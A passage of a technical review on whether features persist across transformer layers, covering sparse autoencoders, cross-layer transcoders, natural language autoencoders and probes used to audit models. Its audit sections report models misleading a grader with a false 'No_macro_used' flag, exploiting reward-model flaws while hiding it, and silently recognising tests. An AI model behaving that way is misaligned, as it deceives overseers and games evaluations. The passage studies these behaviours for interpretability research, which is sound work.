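| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
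| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove old features and unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

On this account, some features exist only at certain depths. For example, the model must assemble a feature for a whole name from tokens, and may later remove it. A feature that persists across stages could also change function, from helping to build other features to making a particular output token more likely.

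The evidence for the halfway boundary is indirect, because both the logit lens and the neuron counts can miss content that lies along different directions from those at the last layer. Lad and colleagues classified a neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix and looking for a few tokens with unusually high or low scores. This method would miss an early neuron that promotes a token along a different direction, which later layers then translate. Part of the apparent change in what the layers do could therefore be a change in the directions they use to represent the same content. The attention measurements don't have this problem, so the case for a distinct early stage is stronger.

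The researchers caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that averages over many tokens may hide the path a particular kind of token takes.

The robustness results are compatible with the stages if layers share a format within a stage but not between stages, much like the blocks of similar layers that the Jacobian lens showed. Tests that report only the average effect at each distance between layers would then hide failures at the boundaries between stages.

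Ensembling also means that adding a feature and removing it can lead to different conclusions about whether it does the same work at two layers. Suppose layers 20, 22 and 24 each add 1 unit along the direction for "Paris". A researcher who adds 1 unit at layer 21 or at layer 25 gets much the same result. But removing the direction at layer 21 removes only 1 of the 3 units, because layers 22 and 24 haven't added theirs yet, while removing it at layer 25 removes all 3. The ablation therefore looks three times as strong at layer 25, even though the direction and its meaning are the same at both layers.

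### Moving steering vectors and probes

The same-effect claim matters in practice because researchers build tools, such as steering vectors and linear probes, from one layer's activation vectors and might want to use them at another layer. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·x + b from an activation vector x to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.

Several results suggest that the choice of layer matters. Lad and colleagues cite earlier experiments on sentiment, truth and simple tasks in which interventions worked best at the depths they assign to feature engineering. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at a range of layers and kept the layer where it had the largest effect. This is reasonable for showing that a latent has some effect, but it hides how much the effect depends on depth.

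Probes and SAE latents can also generalise better at one depth than at another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for signs that Gemma 2 recognises whether it can answer a question. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to train linear probes and find useful SAE latents at layers 20 and 31, then tested both on other kinds of question. At layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate on reading-comprehension questions and the linear probes about 90%. Several latents and the probe from that layer also did well on equations with or without an unknown variable, but those from layer 20 did considerably worse.

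Layer 20 also contained the information, because its SAE had other latents that worked well on the equations, but the search selected different ones. So the same procedure, with the same data and the same label, "answerability", found latents that generalised differently at the two layers. But the researchers fitted new tools at each layer, so the result doesn't show how well a probe from layer 20 would work at layer 31.

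Belrose and colleagues moved translators between layers unchanged, and Ghilardi and colleagues did the same with SAEs. They measured prediction and reconstruction, but did not test whether a feature had the same effect at another layer.

A steering test can go wrong if it uses the wrong baseline. Suppose a vector from layer 10 raises the share of French replies by 40 percentage points at layer 10 but by only 12 at layer 20. It seems to have kept 30% of its effect. But if a vector made specially for layer 20 raises the share by only 15 points there, the old vector is 80% as good as the best alternative, and layer 20 is just a poor place to steer. A better measure is therefore

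retained effect = (effect at layer m of the vector from layer l) / (effect at layer m of a vector made for layer m)

The pushes should again be scaled to the size of the activation vectors at layer m. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

A probe can fail at a new layer even when its direction is still right. Suppose its scores at layer 10 are around 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, with a cut-off at 2. If later blocks add a constant that raises every score by 2, the scores at layer 20 are around 5 and 3. The probe then labels every statement true and is right half the time on a balanced test. Refitting only the cut-off would show that the direction still separates the statements as well as it did at layer 10.

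A direction that works for either probing or steering at a given layer may not work for the other. In the example with French text, a probe along (1, 0) works at layers 5 and 30, but steering along it works only at layer 5.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This lets it describe what the MLP computes as well as what a layer contains. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

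a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)x(l))

ŷ(m) = D(1→m)a(1) + D(2→m)a(2) + … + D(m→m)a(m)

Here x(l) is the vector in the residual stream that the encoder at layer l reads, a(l) is the list of latent activations there, and ŷ(m) is the predicted output of the MLP at layer m. The matrix D(l→m) holds the directions that latents from layer l write at layer m. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active latents.

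The CLT predicts MLP outputs, so it doesn't need to reconstruct what the residual stream merely carries forward. If a layer 3 latent has a strong decoder direction at layer 15, the MLP at layer 15 tends to add something new to the residual stream on tokens where that latent was active.

This makes a strong assumption about persistence, because the latent's contribution at layer 15 depends only on its activation at layer 3. If the model erases the feature at layer 9, the latent still contributes at layer 15 unless some other latent cancels it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the motive, much the same as for crosscoders, is to avoid using several latents for what is conceptually one computation. But the same-effect claim is about whether it is one computation, so a CLT can't settle the claim just by using one latent.

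Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some latents contributed mainly to one layer or a few, others contributed strongly through to the last layer, and most were in between. They also suggest that linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, might capture most of the benefit of giving each latent its own directions. This would be a version of the one-map claim, but they didn't test it.

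### How faithful the replacement model was

The researchers tested how well the CLT describes the model by replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions and letting attention run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model (10 million latents), the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest tokens. CLTs did better than separate transcoders with the same total number of latents. Barez and colleagues caution that the test used a small model and short passages like those in the CLT's training data, and that agreement on the top token is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution.

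Errors build up when each layer of the replacement model receives the imperfect output of the layers before it. For individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a "local" replacement model, which fixes the attention patterns and layer normalisation factors at their original values and adds back whatever the CLT failed to predict. The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

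Better evidence comes from changing something in both models and comparing the results. One layer after such a change, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted shift had exactly the right length, a cosine of 0.8 would give an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the local model gets the size of the immediate effect about right and most of the error is in its direction.

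The discrepancies compounded in later layers, where the predicted direction gradually became less accurate and the predicted size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause the errors in size. The main difficulty for the same-effect claim is that the CLT's predictions are least reliable many layers after an intervention, where the layers in between have had the most opportunity to change the outcome.

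They also calculated how strongly each latent should influence others, then tested these predictions by removing latents from the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on later latents was 0.72. This is good evidence for many of the links the CLT finds, but it doesn't show that the model takes the same intermediate steps.

This method also misses some of a feature's effects. A feature can influence which tokens later attention heads attend to, but the local model keeps the attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the CLT showed that it chose "B" because of latents on the correct option, but not how the attention heads came to attend to that option.

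### Shortcuts that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce simpler explanations partly by merging repeated latents. The average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in a compact notation, the separate transcoders showed a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them all with latents at layer 1.

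If the later layers only amplify the Copenhagen feature, the CLT leaves out little. But in the separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful here. The later Copenhagen latents would then do different work from the first one, since they would partly depend on Denmark latents.

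*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this is a general danger. In a toy model that computes a Boolean function in known steps, cross-layer transcoders could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still reproduce the model's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

Another small example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose the inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1. Layer 1 writes one signal if a = b and another if c = d, and layer 2 reads these and writes a third signal if both are present. All three signals have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A faithful dictionary needs four latents at layer 1, one for each way a pair can match, and one at layer 2. When both pairs match, three latents are active.

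A CLT can instead have a separate layer 1 latent for each of the 12 inputs with at least one matching pair. For example, the latent for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) can use that vector as its encoder direction. Its score is then 4 on (1, 1, 1, 1) and at most 2 on any other input, so a threshold of 3 isolates that input. Each latent writes the correct signals for its input at both layers, so the CLT predicts every MLP output perfectly without any latent at layer 2 and never uses the intermediate result.

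Ameisen and colleagues' penalty favours this solution. The penalty on each latent is a function of its activation times the length of the vector formed by joining its decoder directions for all layers. When both pairs match, this length is √3, or about 1.73, for the shortcut latent, compared with a total of 3 for the three faithful latents. At low activations the penalty is roughly proportional to these totals, and at higher ones it levels off, which favours a single latent even more. Summing the lengths layer by layer, as in a crosscoder, would raise the shortcut's total to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, which is still less than 3.

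In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues had already accepted that even perfect predictions wouldn't guarantee the right mechanism. They hoped to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the CLT predict the MLP output at every layer instead of only the model's final output. Predicting every layer doesn't help in the example, because the shortcut gets every layer right. Varied text should help more. With 20 inputs instead of four, there are more than a million combinations, too many for most dictionaries to memorise. Shortcuts are therefore most likely for common combinations, such as a familiar phrase or a well-known fact.

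Evidence from real language models is preliminary. The study of unfaithful circuits reports that CLTs and separate transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one explanation must be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Separate transcoders can also make mistakes, such as splitting one persistent feature into a chain.

Tests of outputs can't show whether a feature does the same work at another depth either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies CLTs to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Replacing the vectors for image patches in the last two of the encoder's 12 layers changed only 2.5% of the predicted classes. But a shortcut can reproduce outputs as well as a faithful description can, and errors introduced so near the end have few layers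 in which to grow.

An intervention between the steps could distinguish the two explanations. In the small example, erasing the signal for a = b after layer 1 stops the real model from writing its answer at layer 2, but the shortcut latent still writes it. The equivalent test for Copenhagen would remove the Denmark feature partway along the chain. If the later Copenhagen latents weakened, they would be performing a computation that the CLT's layer 1 latents leave out. If they stayed the same, merging them would be justified, at least on that prompt.

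## What this means for interpreting production models

To check whether a feature plays the same role throughout a production model, researchers have to examine the model's activations at several layers. They usually do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and using a separate SAE for every layer produces a very large set of feature dictionaries.

### The cost of covering every layer

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 dimensions. An SAE with a million latents stores an encoder direction and a decoder direction for each latent, so it has

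2 × 1,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 33 billion parameters

One such SAE for every layer adds up to about 4.1 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the model. A crosscoder with a million latents is just as large, because each latent has both directions at every layer, but it has only a million latents for the whole model. (At large compute budgets, it also needs more compute than separate SAEs to match their loss.)

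In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent at the first layer has 126 decoder directions and a latent at the last layer has one, for an average of 63.5.

| Tool | Latents in total | Parameters | Size relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer | 1 million | 33 billion | 0.08 |
| SAE for every layer | 126 million | 4.1 trillion | 10 |
| Crosscoder for all layers | 1 million | 4.1 trillion | 10 |
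| CLT, latents divided among the layers | 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 2.6 |
| CLT, a million latents at every layer | 126 million | 133 trillion | 330 |

Training these SAEs takes less compute than their sizes suggest. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and dictionaries need far fewer tokens than language models do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. With a million latents and 10 billion training tokens per SAE, all 126 SAEs would take about 0.7% of the compute used to train the model. A million latents may be too few, though. With 34 million per layer, the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure rises to about 23%.

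Running the dictionaries is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model in use. An encoder with a million latents needs about 16 billion multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 405 billion. Monitoring one layer would therefore add 4% to the computation, but monitoring every layer would increase it to about six times the original amount. Storage also grows with the number of layers. At two bytes per number, the activation vectors for 10 billion tokens take up 330 terabytes for one layer and 41 petabytes for all of them.

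Grouping neighbouring layers, which saved 42% to 54% of the training compute in Pythia, would reduce these costs but not change their scale.

### Which layers have dictionaries

The single-layer dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 both date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. They expected to find abstract features there, and they also noted that the residual stream is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer, so SAEs on it take less compute to train and run.

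*Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that its set of features is incomplete, and its largest dictionary shows how hard the set is to complete. About 65% of that dictionary's latents were dead, compared with 35% in the middle-sized dictionary and 2% in the smallest. It had eight times as many latents as the middle-sized one but only about four times as many live ones. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so their reconstructions may have missed up to 35% of it even at the chosen layer.

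Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The dictionaries for the two models were therefore trained at quite different depths, and a difference between their features could be due to the depth, the model or the dictionary.

Training SAEs on every layer is feasible for smaller models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only for some layers of Gemma 2 27B. Google DeepMind says the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Llama Scope (2024) covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents per SAE. Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

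Dictionaries also exist for larger open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists one by Goodfire for layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and another with about 65,000 latents for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, halfway through the model. In February 2026, Goodfire described how it collected activations, the data used to train dictionaries, from a trillion-parameter model.

### Describing one layer in words

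Anthropic's 2026 audits also use a tool without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from that text:

text = verbalizer(x(l))

x̂(l) = reconstructor(text)

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, with a reconstructor, which is another copy cut off after layer l. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor reduce the reconstruction error, |x(l) − x̂(l)|².

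A verbalizer that started as a plain copy produced nonsense because it had never received an activation vector in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries of the text leading up to each vector. After this stage, NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activation vectors, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, and NLAs often invent details. For example, one described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a source that did not appear in it. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

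The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each read a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. An NLA for every layer would be even less practical than an SAE for every layer. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one NLA at two-thirds depth would have about 675 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the million-latent SAE. Each description can also be several hundred tokens long, so describing the vector at every token would generate hundreds of times as much text as the original.

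### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

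In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, and found that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's.

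NLAs have also revealed models' reasoning about how they expect to be graded. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros but added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had not written anything to that effect. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers found similar cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.

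Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise that it was being tested. They obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

These are positive findings, so they don't depend on features carrying over to other layers. If the model represents a suspicion at the layer the NLA reads, it represents that suspicion somewhere. But the same method can miss a suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA's output indicated it, partly because the researchers sampled few tokens. If the signs of a suspicion appear at 1% of tokens, a random sample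 of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. But the NLA's output also didn't mention a test at tokens right next to the model's own statement.

The researchers checked these measurements using steering vectors from the audit. They calculated the vectors by comparing activations at every layer for a prompt about being tested with those for a matched control, then added them at every layer. Steering towards test awareness raised the rate that the NLA measured, and steering away from it lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to the right kind of content. It doesn't show what the NLA misses at other layers, because the steering also changed the layer that the NLA reads.

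### Cases where the layer changed the result

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared layers, using a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so.

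An NLA at a layer just before the midpoint often mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs at two-thirds depth mentioned some of the individual biases, but not the reward model. Earlier SAE work on the same model also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. An auditor who read only the later layer would have seen some of the biases but not the explanation connecting them. The Opus 4.6 NLA is also at two-thirds depth.

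The researchers then gave the earlier NLA to an automated auditor, which could use it to identify the root cause of the misbehaviour without the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. But the researchers chose that layer because previous work had already found a relevant feature there. Someone auditing a new model would have no such hint, so the test shows what an NLA can do at a good layer, but not how often an auditor would choose one.

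Choosing the right layer was not enough either. An SAE the researchers trained on the same early layer had latents for individual biases but none for reward-model bias in general. The case also covers only one concept, which researchers had put into the model artificially.

Bazzani and Mossing found similar differences in Qwen3-8B. Their standard NLA reads layer 24, again two-thirds of the way through the model. They tested it on versions of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, although it had been trained only on layer 24. In another test, they added the direction for a concept at layer 12, and the NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

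An NLA for layer 24 would have produced nonsense at layer 12 if the two layers used unrelated formats, so the result supports a partly shared format. It also shows that something easy to read at one layer can be harder to read at a later layer. The model may have removed the secret word by layer 24, or other content may have displaced it from a short description. The researchers chose these six words because early layers worked better for them, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

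### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor believes there is a 20% chance that a model represents a particular kind of deception. The auditor reads one layer and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on two quantities:

chance of detection = s × q

Here s is the chance that the audited layer contains the feature if the model has it at all, and q is the chance that the tool reveals a feature that is there. If the tool never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the feature after a clean result:

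0.2(1 − sq) / (0.2(1 − sq) + 0.8)

The values in the table are illustrative. In the last row, the feature appears at most at one of the three audited layers and is equally likely to be at each.

| Audit | s | q | Chance of detection | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, feature usually persists | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 6.5% |
| One layer, feature is local | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% | 16% |
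| One layer, feature is local, perfect tool | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 15% |
| Three layers, feature is local | 0.9 in total | 0.8 | 72% | 6.5% |

If features are local to a layer, an auditor gains much more from reading two more layers than from a better tool for the same layer, which hardly helps. If features persist across layers, the better tool helps more, because reading more layers would mostly repeat the same test. Even then, a second layer's dictionary might happen to include a feature that the first one lacks.

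The depth of the layer also affects what an auditor can rule out after finding no sign of deception. An auditor who examines only a layer two-thirds of the way through the model can miss a feature that the model used earlier and has since removed, or one that it builds later. If features of the relevant kind persist across layers, the auditor can reasonably say that the model probably doesn't represent the deception in a form the tool can detect.

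Even with persistence, the auditor can't assume that suppressing a feature at that layer would change the model's behaviour. Attention may already have copied the information elsewhere, as with the plural feature that affects a later verb. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered a related difficulty when they tried to change Opus 4.6's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the NLA's description to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and calculated the difference between the resulting vectors, Δ. They then replaced the original vector x with

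x + α|x| · Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength of the push. At a sufficient strength this worked about half the time, sometimes with odd wording. They suggest that the plan may have its main effect at a different layer, though it could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor could have made errors.

### Reading several layers at once

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activation vectors from all 28 layers from 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no benefit. The multi-layer NLA was better than the standard one at finding the six secret words and the concepts added at layer 12, and it performed about as well or better on the other tests. The researchers point out that the improvement on added concepts is unsurprising, since the multi-layer NLA could read layer 12 directly.

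Reading more layers adds little computation here, because processing 28 input vectors takes much less than generating a long description. But the description doesn't identify which layer each piece of content came from, so reading more layers can make an audit more thorough without showing whether a feature persists across layers.

The training target also limits what the NLA's output includes. Bazzani and Mossing note that it may leave out useful information from other layers that doesn't help to rebuild layer 24, much as a tuned lens can discard information that doesn't help to predict the next token. On some of their tests, including one for signs of the method behind a mathematical answer, performance improved early in training and later declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

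Some questions may not be answerable from the activations at any layer. In one test, the NLA had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, or whether the model would have made the same mistake without it. Neither extra layers nor longer training helped much. The researchers suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances.

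An auditor who knows what to look for can train a linear probe for every layer, because probes need little compute. Probes for all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 2 million parameters in total, compared with 33 billion for one SAE with a million latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes or SAEs were better at recognising harmful requests, including requests disguised with new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used a single SAE latent were much worse, and those that used about 20 latents worked on familiar data but less well on the new jailbreaks.

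Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activation vectors, so the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results. It still considers SAEs useful for exploration, since they helped it notice, for example, that the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently.

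The probes were most reliable at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, just before the midpoint. Probes take little compute, so there is little reason to choose one layer in advance. But they need labelled examples of the property, which makes them less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of. The lens of Gurnee and colleagues needs no labels, but it has directions only for single vocabulary tokens. Its matrices for all 126 layers would have about as many parameters as a single SAE with a million latents.

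### Reading neurons instead

Another way to avoid training a dictionary is to interpret the model's own MLP neurons. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that this is much easier than researchers had believed. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation, which are counted separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, according to estimates quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

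He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. He thinks a neuron usually starts with one concept and adds related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap. Different standards could explain part of it. Mowshowitz warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as results of the same test, and the 90% figure also comes from a different model.

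IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still seem to him to combine different meanings. He also doubts that understanding a neuron's main function guarantees a complete picture, because the neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. That objection matters a great deal for audits, which look for rare behaviour. When the essay appeared, Cammarata had not yet published the technical paper that would let others check the audit.

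*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread and proposes a method for describing them. These positions are compatible because a sparse description can still be hard to interpret.

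If Cammarata is right, researchers could cover every layer without training anything, and they would have no seed differences to control for. They would still have to describe a very large number of neurons, about 6.7 million in Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the site's users. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, 85% of the neurons would have none.

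Studying individual neurons also doesn't show whether features carry over to other layers. A neuron at layer 10 shows what one MLP adds to the residual stream there. Researchers would have to follow the direction of that contribution through the layers in between to find out whether it is still present at layer 30, or whether later blocks use it in the same way. A feature that several layers build together would be spread over neurons at different depths, each with its own description. Cammarata expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts that researchers will have to discover.

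In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use different methods for the residual stream, MLPs and attention rather than a single tool.

### Models with several residual streams

The case for persistence relies on a single residual stream that every block adds to. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams. If X(l) is a table with one row for each stream, the update becomes

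X(l+1) = H(l)X(l) + w(l) · block(r(l)X(l))

The matrix H(l) mixes the streams, r(l) sets how much the block reads from each stream, and w(l) sets how much of the block's output each stream receives. All three can vary from token to token.

Mixing can make a feature seem to fade even when no block changes it. Suppose a model has two streams, and each layer keeps 90% of each stream's content in place and moves 10% to the other. A feature that starts with a strength of 1 in the first stream has a strength of 0.55 there after ten layers, because the other 0.45 is now in the second stream. An SAE on the first stream alone might miss the feature.

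A variant from DeepSeek's researchers, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes the rows and columns of H(l) each add up to approximately 1. Mixing then hardly changes the sum of all the streams, so that

total(l+1) ≈ total(l) + (sum of the entries of w(l)) × block(r(l)X(l))

The sum of the streams behaves like an ordinary residual stream, and a feature that no block changes keeps roughly the same reading in it. But each block's input is r(l)X(l), which can weight the streams very differently from the sum. A feature that moves from one stream to another can therefore affect blocks differently, even if its reading in the sum stays the same.

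Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied how small language models use four such streams. Mixing was substantial in the early layers but usually slight later. Removing it from most layers slightly improved a medium-sized model's perplexity on web text, from 26.22 to 25.93, and barely changed a larger model's (24.51 to 24.54). On another dataset, the larger model's perplexity worsened from 50.95 to 55.15. One stream also came to supply most of the blocks' input and receive most of their output.

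To locate the features, crosscoders were trained on the four streams at each of six layers, and each latent was assigned to the stream with its largest decoder norm. One stream had most of the latents in the earliest layers, and another had most of them from layer 4 onwards. The crosscoders compared streams at the same layer, so they don't test whether features persist from one layer to the next.

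Assigning each latent to one stream can also exaggerate the concentration. A latent with decoder norms of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 counts entirely towards the first stream, although it is almost equally strong in all four. The dominant stream also had much longer activation vectors in the later layers, so unless the streams are rescaled first, a latent needs a larger decoder norm in that stream to account for the same share of the vector.

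If production models behaved in the same way, an auditor could learn a lot from the dominant stream. But Alimaskina and colleagues treat this concentration as a flaw, and they reduced it by starting the streams with slightly different scales. This lowered the medium-sized model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65. If a model used its streams more evenly, an auditor would probably need to read all of them. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a million-latent SAE covering four streams would have about 131 billion parameters at each layer.
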